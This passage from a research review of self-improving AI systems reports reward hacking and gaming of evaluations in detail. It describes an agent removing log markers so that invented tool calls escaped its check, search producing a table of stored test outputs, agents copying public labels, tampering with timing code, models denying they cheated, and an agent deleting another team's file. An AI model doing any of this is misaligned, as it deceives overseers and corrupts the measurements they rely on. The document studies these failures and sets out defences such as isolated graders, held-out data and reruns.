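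The results in the twin language support the idea that there are two separate causes. Each expression in that language has exactly one output, so correct rewards remain informative even without a gate. Solvers trained on true outputs stayed near their starting level, while those trained on agreement still got worse. The test had only 150 questions, so luck could easily move a score by four points. The gains of 7 to 10 points with the gate on are therefore only suggestive, but luck can't explain a fall from 0.53 to 0.18.

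With the gate off and the solver trained on agreement, the Python run surprisingly collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. The researchers call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, which can lead the solver's attempts to converge more quickly on the same wrong answer. This explanation seems to conflict with their statement elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The paradox also rests on a comparison of two runs, and in the twin language the run that used true outputs in the proposer's reward ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

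These results come from one small model and two narrow tasks. The researchers' claim that a strict gate is enough for stability may not hold for larger models or for questions that no program can screen. Stability is also a modest goal, since a stable run can still produce clumsy tasks, as Self-Guided Self-Play did without its Guide.

### A gate that leaks

Real filters make mistakes, so the researchers also tried a gate that let through a fixed share of the tasks it should have rejected. In these runs, the solver's reward came from agreement and the proposer's came from its own claimed outputs.

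At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between self-awarded reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on unseen Python programs fell only slightly, from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on the unseen programs was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but it dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

Someone watching only the average over several kinds of coding test could have missed this. At the 40% leak rate, that average was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 measured before training, and it didn't fall below 0.313 until the leak rate reached 70%. Comparing it with a healthy run would have revealed more, since the average with a strict gate was 0.619.

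These results suggest that the system's own reward is a misleading measure to monitor, because it can rise as the system fails. A test of the exact skill being trained reveals a collapse that a broad average hides. The gap gives the earliest warning, but calculating it requires the true answers to at least a sample of the training tasks. It can also give a warning long before any harm appears, as it did at 5%.

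The timing of a leak may also matter. In one run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let it leak at 5%. Accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is odd, because a run with the same leak from the start did fine. The difference could be luck, in which case the other single-run figures deserve some caution too.

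The small leaks didn't enlarge the training pool, and the strict gate had the best final scores. There was reason to hope that a leak would help, because late in training with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool and learning stalled.

### Labels that get worse as questions get harder

The gate in *Survive or Collapse* works because an interpreter can run the proposed programs. R-Zero, the system from the previous section whose questions grew so long, writes mathematics problems in ordinary language and has no comparable check. Its solver answers each question 10 times, and the most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The system keeps a question if between 3 and 7 attempts match the label.

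The same votes therefore determine both the answer and the difficulty. If the solver gives the same wrong answer half the time, the question looks ideally difficult and the wrong answer becomes its label. The filter also discards the questions that the solver answers most consistently, whose labels are probably the most reliable.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model over four rounds of 15 steps each. It compares the standard version, in which the proposer and solver have separate weights, with a version in which one model plays both roles. Google's Gemini supplied the reference answers for checking the labels. The benchmark score is an average over seven mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 42.6 before training.

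| Round | Correct labels, separate models | Benchmark score, separate models | Correct labels, one model | Benchmark score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

By the third round, more than half of the labels in the standard version were wrong. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference on another sample, more labels were correct: 79%, 69% and 63% in the first three rounds. The exact level is thus uncertain, but accuracy fell steeply with both references. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked a similar self-play system against human-verified answers and found that the share of correct labels also fell, from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth.

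Harder questions account for at least part of this. One fixed version of R-Zero's solver got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's, with GPT-4o as the reference.

The standard version's benchmark score still rose until the third round, which fits the idea that scattered errors partly cancel out. The later decline doesn't follow label accuracy closely either. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the only cause, and suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its biases.

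Wei and colleagues slowed the decline in label quality. They gave the proposer a record of the solver's recurring mistakes, which raised label quality in the fifth round from 65% to 72%. They then kept a question only if its most common answer had at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, which raised label quality to 75%. Yang and colleagues note that such safeguards reduce the bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

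Label quality can also improve. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that starts with easy problems with known answers, then uses a fixed pool of unlabelled ones. The share of correct self-made labels on that pool rose from round to round. This may differ from R-Zero's result because no proposer was making the questions harder. However, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* tested the method's settings for longer and found that the gains became marginal or negative after the third round.

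### Agents that grade their own memories

An agent can also grade its own work while its weights stay fixed. Some agents keep a memory of past attempts, grade each one, and look up similar attempts when a new task arrives. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 did so for 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini for 54%.

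A wrong memory with a good grade can cause further mistakes, which the agent may again approve and store. Asadolahi and colleagues model this loop with two equations:

e = e₀ + κp

p = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

Here p is the share of trusted memories that are wrong, and e is the agent's error rate. The error rate would be e₀ if every trusted memory were right, and κ measures how strongly wrong memories raise it. The agent approves a wrong answer with probability ℓ and a right one with probability s. On BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent turns questions into database queries, the measured values were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. If wrong memories had no effect on later answers (κ = 0), the model would predict that 28% of trusted memories are wrong. With the measured κ, it predicts 45%, and the actual share was 42%.

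Asking other models to regrade the factual memories helped little. The correlation between the stored grades and the truth was 0.22. It rose to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded Haiku's memories, and to 0.27 with the average vote of three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes. These three tended to misjudge the same memories that Haiku had overrated, and when they all agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

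For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues used simple checks that didn't require knowing the correct answer. They downgraded a memory if its query crashed, gave different results on repeated runs, returned nothing when the question implied there would be a result, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the memories flagged this way were wrong. Over the benchmark's 1,534 questions, the agent got 52.4% right without a memory, 54.0% with self-graded memories and 56.9% with the downgrading. Self-graded memories therefore added 1.6 points, and correcting some of the mistaken high grades added another 2.9. The size of the second gain is uncertain, since it was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other.

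## How can a system raise its score without getting better?

The agents at the end of the last section inflated their grades because they did their own grading. Moving the grading outside the system prevents that, but the system may still find ways to raise the score without improving. It can interfere with whatever produces the score, or it can satisfy the tests it sees and leave the real job undone. Neither route requires the benchmark's secret answers. (Systems sometimes obtain those too, as a later section describes.)

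### Interfering with the measurement

The clearest case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When this model had a very long record of earlier steps to read, it tended to write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one example, it listed six passing tests from a command that it had never run. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of modifying itself to stop this, and measured its progress as follows:

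1. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its harness put special markers in the log.
2. The scoring code searched the model's own text for these markers. A model that invents a tool call tends to imitate the real calls in its history, markers included, so a marker in the model's text gave the invention away.
3. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 1 point on each for avoiding invented calls. If there were none, it could earn up to 1 more for using real tools every time the harness called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, from 0 to 2.

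The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67, which would fit full marks on two tasks and half marks on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the logging to make invented tool calls easier to detect, then tried remedies such as deleting a tool call from the model's text if the tool had never run.

Agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them. The scoring code needed those markers to detect invented tool calls, so the model could go on inventing them undetected.

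Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. Agent 114 could still defeat these functions without seeing or editing them, because they relied on a log that its own harness wrote. For a benchmark to be external, the system must be unable to change either the scoring code or the evidence it reads.

It's hard to tell whether this was an attempt to cheat. The edit replaced the markers with a neater record of each tool call, and its code comment mentions only the format change, so it may have been a careless tidy-up. Either way, the improvement process would select the agent that had disabled the check over the one that had partly solved the problem. The researchers discovered the difference by inspecting the agent's changes.

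### Passing the tests without doing the job

An agent that doesn't tamper with the measurement can still try to pass the tests rather than do the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 complete programs, ranging in size from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

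The agents received a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. Held-out tests checked the same features in combination. The agents never saw the held-out tests, which also played no part in selection. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group some results, while a held-out test would do both in a single query. The specification requires such combinations to work, and the reference program passes both sets of tests. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

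The most extreme example came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A search procedure called AIDE produced a real compiler early in one run. A later version was just a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table below compares both versions with Claude's C Compiler, which a different project built under human supervision.

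| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler from the AIDE run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored outputs from the same run | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

AIDE chose the table of stored outputs because its selection score came from the visible tests. That score rose by 44 points, but the program could no longer compile anything new.

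Such deliberate tricks were rare. A much more common failure was writing each feature separately, so that the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its code for grouping results, for example, couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables.

Zhao and colleagues accept that this isn't deliberate, but they still count it as reward hacking. That stretches the term, since an agent may lack the skill to make the features work together. A gap of zero doesn't always mean a program is good, because a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero. The gap is more useful as a measure of how far the visible score overstates a program's quality.

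Claude's C Compiler shows how a program can fail at tasks its tests leave out. Its developers had tested it on a large public collection of valid C programs, and it handled all of them correctly. But a compiler should also reject invalid programs, which the collection didn't test. SpecBench includes 61 invalid programs among its 299 held-out tests, and the published figures imply that Claude's C Compiler accepted at least two-thirds of the invalid programs. Its overall held-out score is also inflated, because about half of the held-out tests came from the same public collection.

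### Longer tasks, longer searches and better tests

The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short programs had larger gaps than some long ones.

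Letting the agents search for longer didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse. An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers found a similar pattern when agents tried to make existing code better. It used two sets of tasks:

- On KernelBench, agents sped up 43 kernels, small programs that carry out operations on a graphics chip. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the held-out score was the speed of training a whole model that used the kernel.
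- On ALE-Bench, agents improved algorithms for 10 problems of kinds such as scheduling and packing. The visible score came from a limited set of test cases, and the held-out score from the full set.

In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations, the visible score improved but the held-out score didn't. The problem grew during the search on KernelBench, where the share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

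Some of the kernel agents' shortcuts were plainly illegitimate, such as switching off calculations that training needs. But the definition also includes some honest work, because a kernel might run faster and still make no measurable difference to training if it accounts for little of the total time. The 73.8% is therefore a good estimate of how often the visible score was misleading, but it probably overstates how often the agents cheated.

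The researchers asked each agent to review its own run for signs of reward hacking. The table gives the share of optimisations that improved only the visible score.

| When the agent reviewed its run | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
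| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of these differences are probably noise, since there is little reason to expect a 15% review rate to work much better than both 10% and 20%. Reviewing after each new best score had the best result on kernels and the worst on algorithms. Self-criticism doesn't look like a dependable remedy while the visible score still determines which version is kept.

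The newer *SpecBench* experiments also tried improving the visible tests. When the agents could see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely moved on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help an agent that has the skill but doesn't know what to aim for, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right.

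### What agents do when someone demands a higher score

In *SpecBench*, an agent had to do some work to exploit the visible tests. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) made exploiting the score much easier. Its agents built machine-learning models and received a public score on examples whose correct labels were in the workspace. A private score came from other examples, which the agents never saw. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one.

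In a pilot experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made five runs at a task based on census data. All ten runs reached a public score of 100% by exploiting the public labels, while accuracy on the private examples stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first exploited the labels after an average of 1.4 rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so after an average of 3.6 rounds.

The main experiment used 34 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each of 13 agents attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. An AI judge found exploitation in 403 runs (30%), although the paper's conclusion gives the number as 462. Exploitation occurred on every task, and 12 of the 13 agents did it at least once. Human annotators checked a sample and found that most of the judge's errors were missed exploits, so the true number may be higher.

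The agents mostly either copied the public labels into their predictions or trained their models on them. Copying does not improve the model. On a task to locate characters in Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the labels and got a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00. Training on the labels is less clear-cut, since they are real data and could make the model slightly better, but the public score then no longer measures performance on unfamiliar examples.

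More demanding messages generally led to earlier exploitation. The first exploit came after an average of 19.67 rounds with polite encouragement, 12.17 with abusive messages, and 4.08 with insistent demands. Each average comes from only 12 runs, so the general direction is more reliable than the exact numbers.

In another small comparison, clearer instructions greatly reduced the exploitation. All 12 runs with the standard prompt exploited the labels. When the researchers asked agents to treat the labels as held-out test data, 9 runs still exploited them, and when they explicitly prohibited using the labels for training, tuning or prediction, only 1 did. This suggests that some of the exploitation came from misunderstanding what the user would accept. But one agent with the milder instruction decided not to train on the labels and then copied them into its predictions anyway, which is hard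 to explain as a misunderstanding.

An instruction is also weaker protection in a self-modifying system. Agent 114 removed the markers despite its instruction. Even if nearly all versions obey, selection may favour the version that doesn't.

### Measuring cheating directly

A gap between visible and held-out scores can reflect poor skill as well as cheating, and an AI judge can make mistakes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids both problems by altering the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test expects 2 and 2 to give 5. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so the pass rate directly measures how often agents put passing the tests ahead of the instructions.

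This makes the result easy to interpret, though it measures behaviour in an odd situation. An agent might reasonably guess that the tests are right and the instructions are out of date, unless someone has told it which to trust. A low score also shows only that an agent resists this kind of temptation, so the same agent might still interfere with a log.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers more kinds of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its reward hacking test, which has 25 scenarios and counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows, for some of the models, the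 share of runs in which each one cheated.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

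The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its position relative to the models just above and below it may be luck, but the difference between 4% and 50% is not. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for these public ones itself and keeps the test items private.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

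### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. The US standards agency NIST warns that cheating may become a larger threat to evaluations if more capable models are better at finding new ways to cheat. Chen and colleagues found some support for this when they ranked their 13 agents by private score and by how often each one exploited the public labels. After five rounds, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97.1% of its runs, while the much weaker Llama models almost never did.

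In *SpecBench*, however, the stronger models had smaller gaps. These results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Copying labels mainly requires noticing an opportunity and taking it, which a weak agent may fail to do. Making the parts of a large program work together requires skill, so weak agents leave larger gaps even if they never try to cheat.

Gray Swan's results suggest that training affects how often a model cheats at least as much as capability does. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and one of the most capable models available had the lowest rate. OpenAI's models cheated most often in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and least often in Gray Swan's. The tests are too different to compare directly, but a high cheating rate in one generation of models evidently doesn't have to carry over to the next.

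### Does hiding the checks solve the problem?

Zhang and colleagues report that reward hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, though they give no figures. Hiding the functions seems to have helped, but agent 114 still bypassed them.

Hiding tests and labels works better against some shortcuts than others. An agent can't store the outputs of test programs it has never seen, or copy labels that aren't in the workspace. If AIDE had used *SpecBench*'s held-out tests to choose between versions, the genuine compiler would have beaten the table of stored outputs by 43% to 0%. But an agent can interfere with a log without knowing any of the tests, so hiding them offers little protection against that.

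A hidden check is also less secure if it is used to choose which versions to keep. The agents could not see the held-out tests in *SpecBench* or the checking functions in the hallucination experiment, but only the checking functions influenced selection. If a system tries enough changes, one may happen to score well on the check without making the system better, and selection will then favour it.

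A low cheating rate may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose that each new version of a system has a 0.8% chance of containing a successful cheat, borrowing the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. Over 150 versions, the length of the hallucination experiment, the chance of at least one cheat would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)^150 ≈ 0.70

At a rate of 4.1%, it would be 99.8%. These figures are only an illustration, because Gray Swan's rates measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, not how often they produce versions of themselves that cheat. The calculation also treats the versions as independent, which is probably too simple. A self-modifying system may learn to cheat less over time, and the rate of reward hacking did fall in AIDE², which a later section discusses. It may also learn to cheat more, because new versions build on old ones and may inherit their ways of cheating.

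In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models to study how cheating spreads between agents that can see each other's work. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record.

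Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned down a cheat. These agents didn't modify themselves, but many self-modifying systems give new versions a record of earlier attempts, including failed ones. Removing a cheating version from that record may be safer than keeping it there with a low score.

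## How is a benchmark kept out of the system's control?

Agent 114 was able to disable its own check even though the tests were hidden, because the scoring code relied on a log that the agent's harness wrote. A designer therefore has to protect everything the score depends on: the tasks, the scoring code, the test data and the evidence the scoring code reads.

The simplest method is to tell the system what it may not change. In Autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tries to improve a language model by editing one file, train.py, which contains the model, the training loop and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights). It is told not to edit a second file, prepare.py, which handles the data and the evaluation. The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) explains that this file stays the same so that experiments remain comparable.

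According to a guide by the software company Verdent, that limit is an instruction in program.md, a text file of directions for the agent. The project's setup commands install software, download data and run a trial experiment, but none of them locks prepare.py or moves it out of the agent's reach. An instruction may be enough for a project whose owner reads the changes, but a similar one did not stop agent 114.

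### Deciding in advance what counts as success

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter arrangement. The benchmark consists of 10 research projects, each with code that trains an AI model or alters an existing one. An agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to improve the method. It may rewrite the training loop, the optimiser, the data pipeline and the objective (the quantity that training tries to raise or lower), but it may not change how the result is scored.

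The researchers fixed the scoring before the first run. If C′ is the code that the agent submits, its result is

s(C′) = m(a(C′))

where a(C′) is the model that the code produces and m is the final metric. The project's original code, C, goes through the same procedure with the same hardware and time limit, which gives the baseline s(C). Because m is the same in both cases, the agent can raise its result only by producing a different model.

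Chi and colleagues also chose a common scale for the 10 tasks. A score of 0 means that the model has learned nothing useful, 0.1 matches the baseline, and 1 is the best possible result. For a result x that beats the baseline x_b, the score is

σ(x) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(x_b)) / (φ(x*) − φ(x_b))

Here x* is the best possible result, and φ converts the metric to a scale on which distances are meaningful. In one task, the agent must remove 70% of a language model's weights while keeping its perplexity low. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The original code gives 53.4, and the best submissions reached 13.0. On the raw scale, that is 77% of the way from 53.4 to 1. But perplexity is an exponential, and after taking logarithms, the best submissions cover only 36% of the distance, which gives a score of 0.42. Someone who could choose the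 scale after seeing the results could therefore make the same submissions look twice as good.

Six AI systems made 290 attempts at various levels of reasoning effort. Their average score was 0.166, and the best system averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the system had made the method worse or submitted something that didn't work.

### Moving the scorer out of reach

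The scoring code also has to run where the agent can't interfere with it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in how KernelBench measures a kernel's speed. The scoring code timed kernels with a standard Python clock function. A submitted program could replace that function with one that always returned zero, and the benchmark would then report an infinite speedup.

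In AI4AI-Bench, the agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, and scoring takes place outside its workspace after it has finished. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had to let agents request scores while they were still working. Its research agents try to improve a smaller AI agent by changing that agent's training data, training method and, in two of the five tasks, harness. To get a practice score, a research agent sends a request to a grader in another container. The grader returns the score and a record of each attempt, but the research agent can't open the grader's files.

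Both benchmarks also address the weakness that agent 114 exposed, because the grader runs the submitted model itself instead of relying on a log from the agent.

Sometimes the submitted program has to run alongside the scoring code, for example when the benchmark measures its speed. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added checks to its KernelBench experiments for prohibited code and for programs that reuse the reference program's output, and invalidated any submission that failed. Such checks are useful, but they catch only the tricks that somebody has thought of.

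### Withholding the test data

An agent needs some feedback, so the designer has to provide practice data and keep the final test data elsewhere. Peng and colleagues randomly split the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into 150 for practice and 350 for the final test. The research agent chooses one version for the final test, which the grader runs once without giving the agent any feedback. The most successful research agent on this task, GPT-6-Astra, raised the smaller agent's final score from 32.9% to 53.7%. A version of the same model that people had trained scored 55.4%.

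In AI4AI-Bench, agents can consult a quick practice metric as often as they like, but they can never calculate the final one. But the practice and final data sometimes overlap. One task is to combine 72 image-recognition models into one. The agent practises on 2,000 images, and the final test uses those images and 8,000 others. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they separate the practice and final metrics by "access and timing".

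The overlap probably matters little here. One agent recorded that its best method beat the original by 1.45 percentage points on the practice images. If that gain had been confined to those images, the final score would have risen by only about 0.3 points. Most submissions gained about 0.8 points, so if their practice gains were similar, they must have improved on the unseen images too.

An agent with internet access might find the test data online or download a model that someone else has already improved. Peng and colleagues block external network access and give each agent a list of the training data it may use. The containers in DGM-Hyperagents have no general internet access either, although agents can install common software packages from a local copy.

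Some rules in these benchmarks are still only instructions. In one task, Chi and colleagues ask the agent to train a model to play the puzzle game Sokoban, and forbid the agent to import outside puzzles or reconstruct the ones in the final test. Peng and colleagues tell agents not to train on the practice tasks, but the grader sends the agents detailed records of those tasks. As with the public labels in the previous section, a clear prohibition helps but leaves the agent with something it could exploit.

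Full isolation is still uncommon. Peng and colleagues compared nine benchmarks, including their own, in which AI agents improve AI systems. They judged that only theirs and AI4AI-Bench fully isolated both the test data and the grading, though the grading requirement didn't apply to two of the nine.

### Running the submission again from scratch

When the four hours are over in AI4AI-Bench, the only thing that leaves the agent's workspace is its changes to the source code. Any models it trained, stored results and notes stay behind. The scoring then proceeds as follows:

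1. The system applies the changes to a fresh copy of the project in a new container.
2. The code runs from the beginning for up to 12 hours.
3. The evaluator scores up to three saved versions of the resulting model, and the best one counts.

VibeTraining-Bench omits this step and has the research agent submit a finished model. This takes fewer resources to test, but the model is harder to trust because any effects of training on the practice tasks would be hard to see in its weights. People can read source code to see what it does, and the rerun confirms that it works without leftover files.

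Eight of the 10 tasks involve training, so rerunning 29 attempts at each could take up to 2,784 hours of chip time. The rerun also exposes unfinished work. Of the 290 attempts, 19 left nothing to score, including 11 whose code had looked complete but didn't produce a usable model.

A rerun can't remove an answer that the agent has written into the code itself. The test data must therefore stay hidden as well.

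### Recording every change

People can inspect an agent's changes, as they did with agent 114, only if someone has recorded them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues recorded and published every prompt, tool call, output, code change, failure and test result.

A record can also show what kind of improvement took place. Chi and colleagues used a language model to classify the changes in 263 submissions. It classified 141 as altering only how the training was run, such as its length or learning rate, and 122 as altering how the model learns, such as its objective or the rule for updating its weights. The first group averaged 0.126 and the second 0.226. Stronger systems were more likely to change how the model learns, so the difference doesn't show how much those changes helped.

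Records are often incomplete. In one of Peng and colleagues' runs, the activity log did not account for 36% of the elapsed time. In two other runs, the log was too sparse to show how the agent had spent its time.

### What DGM-Hyperagents can edit

DGM-Hyperagents has more freedom to change itself than most systems. It can rewrite both the agent that performs tasks and the agent that proposes improvements, including their prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and the way they organise calls to the language model. The evaluator, the task data, the language model and the number of iterations are fixed. The rule for choosing which agents become parents is also fixed, except in one trial.

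The system can therefore edit its own logging, which agent 114 exploited. This is less dangerous here because the evaluator checks the agents' answers, not their logs.

In the trial, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The initial rule chose them at random, and at each step the newest agent in the archive selected the next parents using its own version of the rule. The comparison runs used either random selection throughout or the researchers' handcrafted rule, which favours high scorers with few offspring. The table gives the average test score on two kinds of task: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The starting agent scored 0.030.

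| How parents were chosen | Test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| By a rule the system could edit | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| By the handcrafted rule | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. There were only five runs of each method, so the trial could have missed a real difference.

The edits themselves were sensible. In every run, the system soon came up with a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound. This ranks each agent by

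score + w × √( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) )

where n is the number of children the agent already has, N is the total number of children and w is a weight. The second term gives an advantage to agents that the system has rarely tried. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some explored more when progress stalled. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this added complexity made the rules too sensitive to beat the simpler handcrafted one.

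Their reasons for keeping the outer process fixed include stability, safety and comparability. But they also argue that a system isn't fully self-modifying if it can't change how it selects and evaluates agents. They report that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations, and suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be partly responsible.

The trial gives little reason to hurry to let agents edit the selection rule, since the handcrafted rule did at least as well as the editable one and the explanation for the plateau is a guess. Letting an agent edit the evaluator would be much riskier, because it could then change the test scores. An agent that controls only selection could favour its own descendants, but their scores would still show whether they were any good.

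### Looking for flaws before the benchmark is used

Even a perfectly isolated benchmark can accept bad answers. Zhong and colleagues examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work through a command line. They asked three frontier models to pass each task's checks without doing the job or seeing the scoring code. On 323 tasks (16%), at least one model succeeded. One task required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The agent could pass by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text.

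People usually repair such flaws one at a time, after an agent has exploited them. Zhong and colleagues automated the search for flaws with three AI agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver.

1. The solver tries the original task up to four times. If it never succeeds, the researchers leave the task out.
2. The hacker makes up to three attempts to pass the checks without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, the fixer rewrites the scoring code to block that method.
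4. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.
5. The process returns to step 2, for up to 10 rounds, and ends early if the hacker fails all three attempts.

The solver is needed because the easiest way to stop cheating is to reject nearly everything. On KernelBench, the researchers saved money by testing each repair with a stored reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate method of compiling code, and this error went undetected because the reference solution didn't use that method.

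The hacker in the loop was Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model. To compensate, Zhong and colleagues let it read the scoring code. On one KernelBench task, it slowed down the reference program, which raised the reported speedup to 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without access to the scoring code, no agent found this trick.

The table shows how often stronger models could cheat before and after the repairs. In the tests with known exploits, the researchers told the model which one to try.

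| Benchmark | Attacker | Known exploit supplied | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 39% | 17% |

The difference between the benchmarks probably comes from how they are built. The KernelBench tasks in the experiment all use the same scoring code, so a repair discovered on one task protects the rest. The researchers ran these KernelBench tests on the first task, and all the repairs in its final scoring code came from 13 other tasks. The 77 Terminal-Bench tasks each have their own tests, and fewer repairs carry over. Even the zeros mean only that these two models failed, and stronger models have appeared since.

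Researchers should do all this before the benchmark goes into use, because if they repair it halfway through a run, they will have to test the earlier versions of the system again.

### A secure test of the wrong thing

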